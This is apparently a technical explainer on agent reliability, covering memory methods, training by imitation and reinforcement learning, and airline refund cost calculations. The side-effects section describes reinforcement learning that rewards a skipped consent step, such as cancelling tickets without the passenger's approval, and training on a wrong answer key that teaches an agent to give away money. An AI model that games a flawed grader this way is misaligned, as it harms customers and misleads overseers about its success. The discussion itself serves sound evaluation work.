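| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 32.8% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
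| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.3% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 45.0% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, memory usually helped. Including two other methods the team tested, Reflexion and AutoRefine, 58 of the 63 results with memory were better than the result without it. But ExpeL cut Llama's success on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%, while raising Qwen's by 18 points and Gemma's by 24 on the same benchmark. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama wrote worse rules or was worse at following them. Either way, a developer can't assume that a memory method will work with a new model just because it worked with the old one.

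Saving both runs and rules was worse than saving runs alone in seven of the nine settings. The team also tested the effect of keeping guidance more directly, by comparing agents that discarded it with agents that saved it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
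| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest that a wrong rule in an agent's memory can lead the agent to infer the same rule again. The agent acts wrongly because of the rule, saves that run, and later infers the rule from it. Deleting the original rule wouldn't stop this, because its effects remain in the saved runs. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In most of six settings, rules were more often associated with failure if they came from runs that had used other rules associated with failure. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since every rule connected with them would be associated with failure.

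Another of their experiments suggests that a wrong rule doesn't always do much damage. On 30 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in phone and web apps, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. That is about five more tasks with the useful rules than without any, and about one fewer with the wrong ones.

Having a stronger model approve rules before saving them doesn't guarantee that they will help. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 approve each new rule raised the success rate of the rules-only agent from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to the agent with temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

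### Tasks that memory gains and loses

An average score can rise even if memory makes the agent fail many tasks it used to solve. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted gains and losses separately. They ran an agent without memory three times on each of 821 tasks from five benchmarks, and treated a task as solved if at least two runs succeeded. The agent solved 649 tasks and failed 172. They then ran it three times with each of five memory designs.

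Three of the designs were existing methods. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful runs into reusable procedures, ReasoningBank draws strategies from successes and failures, and ExpeL keeps its list of rules. The fourth gave the agent short lessons from past runs. The fifth, the team's own WikiTrace, gave it the same lessons with links to the runs they came from. The table adds up the average counts that the paper reports for each benchmark:

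| Memory | Gained, of 172 failed tasks | Lost, of 649 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 62 | 64 |
| Lessons only | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 113 | 26 |

To see how many of these changes were due to chance, the team ran the agent three more times without memory. In these reruns, the agent failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it had solved before, across the eight sets of tasks in the five benchmarks. The three existing methods had similar or higher loss rates, so most of their losses may be due to chance. The loss rate was 6.5% with lessons only and 4.5% with WikiTrace, both lower than in the reruns without memory. This suggests that these memories made the agent more consistent on tasks it could usually do.

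Some losses do seem to come from memory. The team examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three original runs. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and found the point where they diverged. It traced 52% of the failures to something in memory that the agent had followed:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was correct but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
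| The agent misread or misused a correct item | 45 |
| The agent followed one item when another fitted better | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

One wrong item came from ALFWorld, where some tasks require the agent to look at an object under a lamp. ExpeL had inferred that the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was nearby, on the surface or in the agent's hand. The agent has to hold the object. In one of the runs ExpeL used to infer this rule, the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. When an agent with this rule had to look at a vase, it turned on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and stopped.

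In an AppWorld task, an agent applied a correct memory to a situation it didn't fit. A man called Ronald had sent a message asking for something to be done about an Amazon order. The agent did it, but it also remembered a lesson about replying to people who ask for information, so it sent him a confirmation. The run failed because nobody had asked for the confirmation.

The 52% is a rough estimate. The judge relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect why it acted, and some of these runs might have failed without memory too.

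### Linking lessons to their evidence

WikiTrace keeps three layers for each past run: up to three short lessons, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the full record. The agent starts each task with all the lessons. It is instructed to open the evidence if an action fails, or if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. In the lamp example, an agent that opened the record could have found that the task didn't end until the pencil was in its hand.

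The average score across the eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons only and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 13 of the examined failures with WikiTrace and 26 with lessons only. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than lessons only.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's access to the evidence. Access probably explains part of it, because WikiTrace's lead was larger in runs where the agent opened a past record. But WikiTrace also did better than the lessons-only design in runs where the agent opened nothing. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. The two designs also have different instructions, so telling an agent to be careful with its lessons may bring some of the benefit without any links. A fair test would give the lessons-only agent the same warning.

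The benefit also depends on the kind of work. On the retail tasks of τ³-bench, the benchmark closest to an airline's customer service, the agent scored 86.8 without memory and 88.2 with WikiTrace, a difference well within the variation between trials. With each of the other four designs, the agent scored lower than it did without memory. Most of WikiTrace's gain came from games and apps with hidden rules that the agent could learn from experience. A customer-service agent already has the company's policy in its prompt, so it may have less to learn.

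### Does memory make an agent more consistent?

None of these memory results uses pass^k, so they give only indirect evidence about consistency. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring consistency, because it ran a web-browsing agent five times per task and looked only at tasks the agent solved at least once. On those tasks, saved procedures raised the average success rate from 74.5% to 79.0% and cut the average number of steps from 25.2 to 20.2.

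That measure can fall even when the agent improves, because memory can change which tasks the average includes. If memory helps the agent solve a hard task once in five runs, that task enters the average at 20% and pulls it down.

Copying could make an agent more consistent in both good and bad ways. Suppose an agent solves each of ten tasks 80% of the time. Its memory then contains good examples for eight of the tasks, which raises their success rates to 95%, and wrong rules for the other two, which lowers theirs to 20%:

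| | Success rate | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 80% | 51% |
| With memory | 80% | 69% |

Only the results for each task show both that the agent became much more consistent and that it got worse at two tasks it used to do fairly well. The average success rate doesn't show the first change, while pass^3 doesn't show the second.

When an agent learns from its runs, giving each test run a fresh start includes restoring a saved copy of the agent's memory. Otherwise, what the agent remembers from its first run of a task may help it on the second or lead it to repeat a mistake. The results apply only to the memory tested, so the developer should repeat the test as the memory grows.

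### A memory for the airline

The evidence supports a fairly cautious design:

1. Save the records of runs whose outcome the airline has verified, and label each one as a success or a failure. Failures are worth keeping. In Lee and colleagues' tests on two benchmarks, lessons from failed runs alone helped more than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. This is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' results, because their agents reused wrong solutions as examples to follow, without a label.
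2. Write guidance from these records when a task needs it, and discard it afterward. If the airline does keep a rule, it should store the runs behind the rule, the date and the conditions under which it applies. When the fare policy changes, staff can then find the rules that depend on the old one.
3. Avoid repeatedly rewriting the whole memory. Adding a separate lesson for each run, as WikiTrace does, keeps an error in one lesson from spreading to the others. The list will eventually become too long for the prompt, and the agent will then need a search that can miss the right lesson.
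4. Before putting a new memory into use, count the tasks that the agent loses with it, as Lee and colleagues did. The memory should not lose more tasks than plain reruns without it do.
5. Look at every lost task that involves a payment or a cancellation, even if the total is no higher than chance. If the agent followed a wrong rule, remove the rule and also any saved runs in which the agent acted on it, since it could infer the same rule from them again.

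## Training the model on agent tasks

An agent that keeps its lessons as text has to find and reread the right ones on every run. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the agent behaves differently without a reminder. Training takes more work than editing a prompt, and the developer needs either an open-weight model or a fine-tuning service from the model's owner.

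### Copying successful runs

The simplest method is imitation. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, used it to teach smaller models to answer questions with a Google search tool:

1. GPT-4 attempted questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts.
2. The team kept 500 runs that ended in the right answer.
3. It trained a smaller model to reproduce GPT-4's reasoning and tool calls.
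4. It tested the smaller model on 500 other questions, without worked examples in the prompt.

Training raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 14.8% to 26.2%. It also helped GPT-3.5, especially when the search tool was faulty:

| Search tool | GPT-3.5, prompted | GPT-3.5, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.4% | 39.2% |
| Returns nothing half the time | 20.8% | 33.6% |
| Returns a random result half the time | 22.6% | 37.2% |

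Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model learned to respond well to useless searches because GPT-4's runs included examples of this. That is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those runs.

Imitation needs enough examples. With 100 or 200 runs, the Llama models did not even learn the format for tool calls. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) reports that an agent trained on 162 successful runs did worse on HotpotQA than an untrained agent with six examples in its prompt.

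### Learning from the grader's verdict

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own runs. A common version, called GRPO, works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A grader gives each run a 1 or a 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each run's score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the actions in above-average runs become more likely and those in below-average runs less likely.
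5. The updated model attempts more tasks.

Suppose an airline agent passes five of eight runs of a rebooking task. The average score is 0.625, and each run counts by its difference from that average, so a success counts as +0.375 and a failure as −0.625. If all eight runs pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore has the most effect on tasks that the agent solves some of the time, which are also the tasks that lower its pass^k.

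In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday phone and web apps. The model beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. It learned to consult the apps' documentation, make fewer unwarranted assumptions and recover from setbacks.

### Small add-on weights

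Imitation and reinforcement learning can change all of a model's weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small addition called a LoRA adapter. The weights are mostly stored in large tables of numbers (matrices). For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, A and B, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness (rank) of 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

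Fine-tuning with LoRA can give lower accuracy than training all of a model's weights. In *FireAct*, Llama-2-7B reached 26.2% accuracy with LoRA and 30.2% with full training. But LoRA needed only one consumer graphics card, while full training needed four data-center processors. An operator can also load a LoRA adapter for one task and remove it for the next.

### Ten tasks, before and after

Training can make an agent far more reliable without making any new task solvable. Suppose an agent has ten tasks:

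| | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Six medium tasks | 60% | 100% |
| One hard task | 5% | 0% |
| One impossible task | 0% | 0% |
| Average success rate | 56.5% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 33% | 80% |
| pass@100 | 90% | 80% |

Training more than doubles pass^3, because a task solved 60% of the time is solved three times in a row only 22% of the time (0.6³). The trained agent can't do anything it couldn't do before, and it no longer solves the hard task, which it used to solve about once in twenty attempts. With four or more attempts per task, the untrained agent solves more tasks at least once. But an airline would still prefer the trained agent, because it gets only one chance with each customer.

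### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

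A model given many attempts could reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones. They did not test agents that use tools over many steps, but suggest that training them might go further.

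Later work on mathematics mostly supports them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing for a 14-billion-parameter model, but it used only 30 problems, and the 2.1-point gain on a single attempt amounts to less than one problem. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, provides much better evidence from 20 trained models, which he compared with their originals on mathematics and physics. He divided each change in the single-attempt score into three parts:

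- Finishing: the model answers before it reaches the token limit.
- Reliability: the model is right more often when it does answer.
- Reach: the model solves problems that the original finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the problems for which the reverse is true.

With tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. For sixteen of the models, the original almost always finished within the limit used in training. On physics problems, these models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and only 0.2 from finishing. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four problem sets. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved and confirmed the result for only 3.5% of them.

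The finishing result matters to agent developers because scaffolds also limit tokens and steps. If a trained agent seems more reliable, it is worth testing both versions again with a higher limit, because some of the gain may come from shorter runs. Shorter runs are useful, but it may be possible to get them without training.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested the question on an agent with a search tool. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and gave each version 64 attempts at every test question. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version solved at least once:

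| Questions | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the agent solved five dependent-search questions that it hadn't solved before and failed one that it had. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training gives agents new abilities on tasks that require gathering information in sequence, but the evidence is thin. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, and the agent had the same split on the independent searches. An agent that could already solve a question in 2% of attempts before training would also have a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

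The difference between the two training methods is better supported. On the dependent searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating agent never solved, and the imitating agent solved only one that the other never did (p = 0.02). But the team built the runs for imitation from the dataset's notes on which facts each answer needs, and training on real successful runs might have worked better.

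The trained and original agents were about equally accurate on a single attempt, so reinforcement learning did not make the agent more reliable in this experiment. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise, in which training concentrates existing ability on tasks where the model already succeeds and may add some ability on tasks near the limit of what it can do. For agents, the first effect is much better established than the second.

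### Training and pass^k

Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, report both the success rate and pass^4 for small customer-service agents. Their method adds a critic, a separate model that judges each action before the agent takes it:

1. Qwen3-32B attempts 500 retail training tasks from τ-bench, five times each.
2. A group of models, which can see the correct actions where available, labels each of its actions as valid or invalid and explains why.
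3. A small model learns from these labels to act as the critic, without seeing the correct actions.
4. Qwen3-32B attempts the tasks again, and revises its action whenever the critic objects.
5. The small agent learns to imitate the successful runs from this second round.

The table shows results on the retail test tasks, with the success rate first and then pass^4:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
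|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% / 6.1% | 14.1% / 5.2% |
| Imitating ordinary successful runs | 27.6% / 12.2% | 27.6% / 12.2% |
| Imitating runs with the critic | 26.1% / 16.5% | 30.0% / 14.8% |

Ordinary imitation nearly quadrupled the smaller model's success rate but only doubled its pass^4. Runs with the critic gave a slightly lower success rate but a higher pass^4, by about five tasks out of 115. This is encouraging, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

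The critic can also check an agent's actions after training. When the 8-billion-parameter critic checked an untrained Qwen3-32B agent, the average success rate fell slightly, from 31.7% to 30.4%, but pass^4 rose from 11.5% to 19.5% because the agent succeeded more consistently on the same tasks. Using GPT-4.1 as the critic instead cut pass^4 to 6.0%. GPT-4.1 objected to correct actions in 46.8% of all its judgments, compared with 11.4% for the trained critic.

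Synthetic conversations are another source of training data. In *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, Cho, Jeong and Park (2026) had one model play a customer who asks for one or two things at a time, gives feedback and changes topic. Another model answered, in some cases using tools connected to a real database. After training on these conversations, Qwen3-30B's success rate on τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks rose from 22.8% to 42.1%. Its success rate rose by 3.4 points on the retail tasks and did not rise on the airline tasks.

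Cho and colleagues also plot higher pass^k for the trained models in all three domains. Some of their training conversations used τ²-bench's own databases, though, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test environment. A company that trains on conversations about its own systems would have the same advantage, but it shouldn't expect such gains from someone else's data.

### Training with faulty tools

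An agent that has only seen working tools may not know what to do when one fails. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how 22 kinds of disturbance affected 21 models. Typos and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%, runtime errors by about 30%, and misleading tool descriptions by about 40%. Princeton's dashboard showed the opposite order, with agents coping with faults but struggling with paraphrases. The models in *AgentRobustBench* were mostly much smaller than Princeton's. Every run in its fault tests also met a fault, whereas few of the faults Princeton injected reached the agent.

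The team then used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on requests with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Compared with the same training on clean requests, this closed about 27% of the accuracy gap caused by runtime errors, even though the training included no such errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model retry more persistently.

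In the test, the first tool call always fails, and the model gets full credit for repeating the correct call. Repeating a flight search that timed out is harmless, but repeating a payment that may already have gone through could charge the customer twice. Training for fault tolerance should therefore include tasks where the agent has to check what happened before it tries again.

Too many tool failures can also interfere with learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned almost as well when a few tool calls failed at random during training as when none did. When 10% failed, it learned more slowly and did clearly worse on the test. Real tools may fail more often than that. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool results across nine benchmarks, and about 14% were errors, some of which the agents probably caused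 with bad arguments.

Imitation can directly teach agents to recover from errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that PALADIN, which trains agents on runs with injected errors and successful recoveries, raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. But in Saeidi and colleagues' customer-service tests, PALADIN scored 14.9 points lower on pass^4 than an agent with the trained critic. The tools in τ-bench always respond, so agents there fail mainly by choosing wrong actions, and training on error messages may do little to prevent that. Errors that produce no message are also the hardest to notice, because a wrong price looks just like a correct one.

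### A stronger model takes over

Ordinary imitation has a basic weakness. The training runs contain only the situations that the stronger model got itself into, and a weaker model makes mistakes that the stronger one would never have had to repair. Luo and colleagues, whose diagnosis of ten command-line agents found many missed errors and failed repairs, designed a training method around this problem:

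1. The weaker model, or student, works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same history and the same files. An added instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any errors and check again.
3. The grader tests the result, and the team keeps only the runs that pass.
4. The team deletes the added instruction and trains the student to reproduce only the stronger model's part of the run.

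For comparison, they trained the same students to copy GLM-5.2's runs from start to finish. For each student, both methods used the same set of 7,400 to 7,600 tasks. The tasks were command-line work like that in Terminal-Bench 2.1, so SWE-bench Verified tests whether the training carries over to software repairs.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Copying whole runs | Stronger model takes over |
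|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Terminal-Bench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The takeover method raised success on Terminal-Bench by 9.7 to 16.9 points and changed SWE-bench scores by −2.2 to +4.3 points. Copying whole runs lowered SWE-bench scores by 6.4 to 25.9 points. GLM-5.2, the stronger model that the students copied, solves 83.3% of the SWE-bench tasks, so the drop didn't come from copying a model that is bad at them. The two benchmarks used different scaffolds, and students that copied every action may have overfitted to one of them. These students also trained on more of GLM-5.2's text than the takeover students did,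 which may have changed them more.

The paper doesn't report pass^3, but its other figures show that the 27-billion-parameter model became more consistent after takeover training. The trained model solved 63 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three runs, and 169 of its 267 runs succeeded. It therefore failed only 20 runs on those 63 tasks, so it solved at least 43 tasks all three times. By the same reasoning, the untrained model solved at most 37 tasks all three times, and the model trained to copy whole runs solved at most 42. Those two models would reach these limits only if their failures fell on as few tasks as possible, so the real differences are probably larger.

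Training improved the three student models' first solutions as well as their checking. On average, their first complete solution was correct 5.5 percentage points more often, and the work after it added another 7.2 points.

### Self-Direction, a library of trained lessons

Kansal and colleagues use training to store lessons from individual mistakes. Their method, Self-Direction (October 2026), needs no stronger model:

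1. The agent attempts a task with its ordinary weights.
2. If the grader rejects the result, the agent learns only the general type of failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps.
3. The agent studies its failed run and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead.
4. The software trains a LoRA adapter on these examples and stores it with a description of the task.
5. The agent tries again with the adapter loaded. If it fails, the software removes the adapter, and the agent makes a final attempt knowing only that an earlier one failed.
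6. When the agent fails a later task, the software compares that task's description with the stored ones. It loads an existing adapter if one is similar enough and trains a new one if not.

Reflection and training together take about eight minutes per adapter on one high-end processor. An adapter for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 is about 85 megabytes.

The agent solved 43 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 on all eight runs, up from 23. Its average success rate rose from 51.8% to 64.0%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once rose from 74.2% to 80.9%. The 43 tasks include all 23 that it had previously solved every time.

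The increase from 23 to 43 fully reliable tasks is weak evidence that the lessons last, because each of the eight runs repeated the whole learning process independently. The agent also had up to three attempts per run, compared with one for the original agent, and the grader's verdict determined whether it could try again. As with the retries on OSWorld, the extra attempts could raise the number of fully reliable tasks even if the agent learned nothing. Kansal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be fair in terms of computation.

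They provide a fairer test as well. They took tasks the agent had previously failed and presented each one three more times, allowing up to two attempts each time with or without the stored lessons. These are the numbers of tasks solved all three times, calculated from the published percentages:

| Benchmark | Earlier failures | Plain retries | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 101 | 7 | 20 |
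| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44 | 6 | 7 |
| Claw-Eval | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 185 | 18 | 35 |

Overall, the lessons nearly doubled the number of lasting repairs. Most of that gain came from GAIA. On Terminal-Bench, where the eight-run result looked impressive, the lessons added only one task with a lasting repair.

Some of what the agent learned also helped it with new tasks. With 28 adapters trained on GAIA's easiest questions, its success rate on 86 harder questions rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, compared with 43% for two attempts without the adapters.

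The full method recovered 27.7% of the GAIA tasks that the agent had failed at first. Keeping the lessons in a text file recovered 18.1%, and training one adapter on all the lessons together recovered at most 16.7%. The agent needs the right adapter, because when it was deliberately given the least similar one, it recovered only 9.6%, fewer than with a plain second attempt. The selection rule therefore needs a minimum similarity. On these benchmarks, a cutoff of 0.55 prevented every adapter from being loaded for tasks from the other two benchmarks, and in some cases results began to worsen below 0.30.

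For an airline, retrying with an adapter works only if someone, such as the passenger or a member of staff, notices the failure. The airline must also be able to undo the failed attempt, or the retry may start from a canceled ticket. Every new task still goes first to the unchanged model, so the first attempt is no better than before. The airline could load a matching adapter from the start, but a bad match might make the agent fail a booking it would otherwise have got right. Adapters also work only with the model they were trained on, so an airline that changes models must train them all again.

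### Side effects

The best-documented side effect of this training is worse performance on other tasks. Another example, besides the drop on SWE-bench after copying whole runs, is Saeidi and colleagues' smaller agent. When it was trained only on retail tasks, its pass^4 on airline tasks fell from 24% to 12%, or from 12 tasks to 6. Ordinary imitation reduced it to 8%. On healthcare tasks, training with the critic raised pass^4 from 10% to 30%, but that is only four more tasks out of 20. The paper reports an average gain outside retail, which obscures this variation.

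The airline score may have fallen partly because the untrained model passed some tasks by doing nothing. In some airline tasks the agent should refuse the request, so an agent that takes no action leaves the database in the correct state. A developer who sees a drop like this should check whether the agent has lost a skill or has only started acting on requests it should refuse.

Cho and colleagues' results show no sign that training on tool use also teaches a model to call tools when none is suitable. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool calls, their 30-billion-parameter model correctly made no call in 83.8% of such cases after training, up from 80.6%. When a suitable tool was available, the share of cases in which it made a call fell from 100% to 88.9%, but judging by the percentages, this part of the test has only about 18 questions.

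Training can also make an agent more overconfident, as it did for Xuan and colleagues' search agent. Any confidence threshold therefore needs to be reset after training, as it does after switching models.

Reinforcement learning also strengthens any behavior that passes the grader, including behavior the grader should have rejected. For example, τ-bench's airline grader can pass an agent that cancels a ticket without the passenger's consent. If skipping that step makes runs shorter or more likely to finish, training could make an occasional violation routine, and both the success rate and pass^k would rise. A wrong answer key can also teach bad behavior: an agent trained on the task that wrongly requires a $150 certificate would learn to give away money. Developers should correct the grader before training on it, and regularly read some of the passing runs for violations it doesn't check.

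## Deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use

Suppose tests show that the airline's agent gets 99% of refunds right. Whether that is good enough depends on how many refunds it handles, how much a wrong one costs, whether staff can undo it, and who checks refunds before the airline pays them.

At 1,000 refunds a day, a 99% success rate means about 10 wrong refunds a day, or 3,650 a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies volume by failure probability to turn test results into expected incidents. This calculation is a first approximation because it assumes failures are independent. An agent that misreads the rule for one canceled flight could get every refund for that flight wrong in one afternoon.

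If the airline will accept an average loss of L a day, handles N tasks a day, loses C on each failure that takes effect, and catches a share d of failures first, the failure rate it can tolerate is

p = L / (N × C × (1 − d)).

The table applies this to invented cases, with an acceptable loss of $100 a day. It leaves out the cost of checking.

| Work | Tasks a day | Cost of a failure | Caught first | Tolerable failure rate |
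|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, no review | 1,000 | $50 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Refunds, staff review | 1,000 | $50 | 80% | 1% |
| Refunds, staff later recover most of the money | 1,000 | $10 | 0% | 1% |
| Cancellations on full flights | 100 | $1,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Draft replies that staff edit | 1,000 | $5 | 90% | 20% |

The 99% agent is good enough for the second and third rows but not for the first or fourth. Failures that the airline could not survive or repair need their own strict limit, because average loss is the wrong measure for them.

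Legal liability is easy to overlook when deciding whether an agent is reliable enough. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent approves a refund in three of five identical cases and denies it in the other two, the company is enforcing its policy unevenly, which creates legal liability.

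### When human review pays for itself

Suppose staff check all 1,000 refunds, at a cost to the airline of $1 each, and catch 80% of the errors. Two wrong refunds a day then get through instead of ten.

| | No review | Review of every refund |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds that take effect, per year | 3,650 | 730 |
| Daily cost if a wrong refund costs $50 | $500 | $1,100 |
| Daily cost if a wrong refund costs $200 | $2,000 | $1,400 |

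Each check prevents 0.008 wrong refunds on average (0.01 × 0.8), so it saves money only if a wrong refund costs more than $125. The airline should therefore probably review only large refunds.

The least certain number in this calculation is the 80% of wrong refunds that reviewers are assumed to catch. Reviewers who see 99 correct refunds for every wrong one may start approving refunds without checking them. If they caught only 30% of the wrong ones, seven a day would get through and the review would still cost $1,000. An airline can measure its reviewers' actual catch rate by slipping refunds with known errors into the queue.

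Reviewers also reject correct work. In an example from *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. A checker with those error rates would stop one or two of the airline's ten wrong refunds each day and block 18 correct ones. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones may judge much better, but the airline needs to know both of its checker's error rates before deciding whether an automatic check is worth having.

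### How many clean runs a claim needs

An agent that fails with probability p on each run has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below p, the tester needs n runs without a failure, where n is large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is less than 0.05.

| Claimed success rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Above 99% | 299 |
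| Above 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| Above 99.99% | about 30,000 |
| Above 99.999% | about 300,000 |

The number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the number in the first row rises to 473.

These are the minimum numbers, and a good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the 99% standard comfortably but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A company that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the requirement should plan for a much larger test.

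### Thirty tasks run ten times

Running 30 refund requests ten times each also gives 300 runs, but it is much weaker evidence than running 300 different requests once each. Suppose the agent always mishandles refunds for tickets paid for partly with vouchers, which make up 5% of the airline's refunds, and handles all others correctly. Thirty randomly chosen requests would include none of these 21% of the time, and the agent would then pass all 300 runs despite a true failure rate of 5%. With 300 different randomly chosen requests, the chance of missing the problem would be about 2 in 10 million.

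If an agent completes 30 tasks without failing, the tester can rule out only problems that affect more than about 10% of requests. Repeating the same tasks doesn't lower that threshold, but the tester still needs to repeat them to measure consistency and estimate pass^k.

The requests must also resemble the agent's real work. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that benchmark tasks are a convenience sample, chosen because they were available. It finds that agents' rankings carry over to new conditions better than their scores do. In one test on Online Mind2Web, the predicted ranking remained accurate even though the predicted scores were worse than guessing the average. An airline can therefore use a benchmark to choose which agents to test, but not to predict how many refunds will go wrong.

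The best test set is a random sample of the airline's own requests. At 1,000 requests a day, the airline would have 3,000 in three days. The agent could propose a refund for each one while staff kept making the decisions.

### What testing cannot show

Engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the average wait for a single failure would be more than a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

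They allow an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested much faster than they operate. Refund agents partly fit this description, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But someone also has to work out the right answer to each test. If that takes five minutes per refund, 3,000 tests take 250 hours of staff time and 300,000 take 25,000 hours. Showing 99.9% reliability is therefore realistic for many companies, but showing 99.999% usually isn't.

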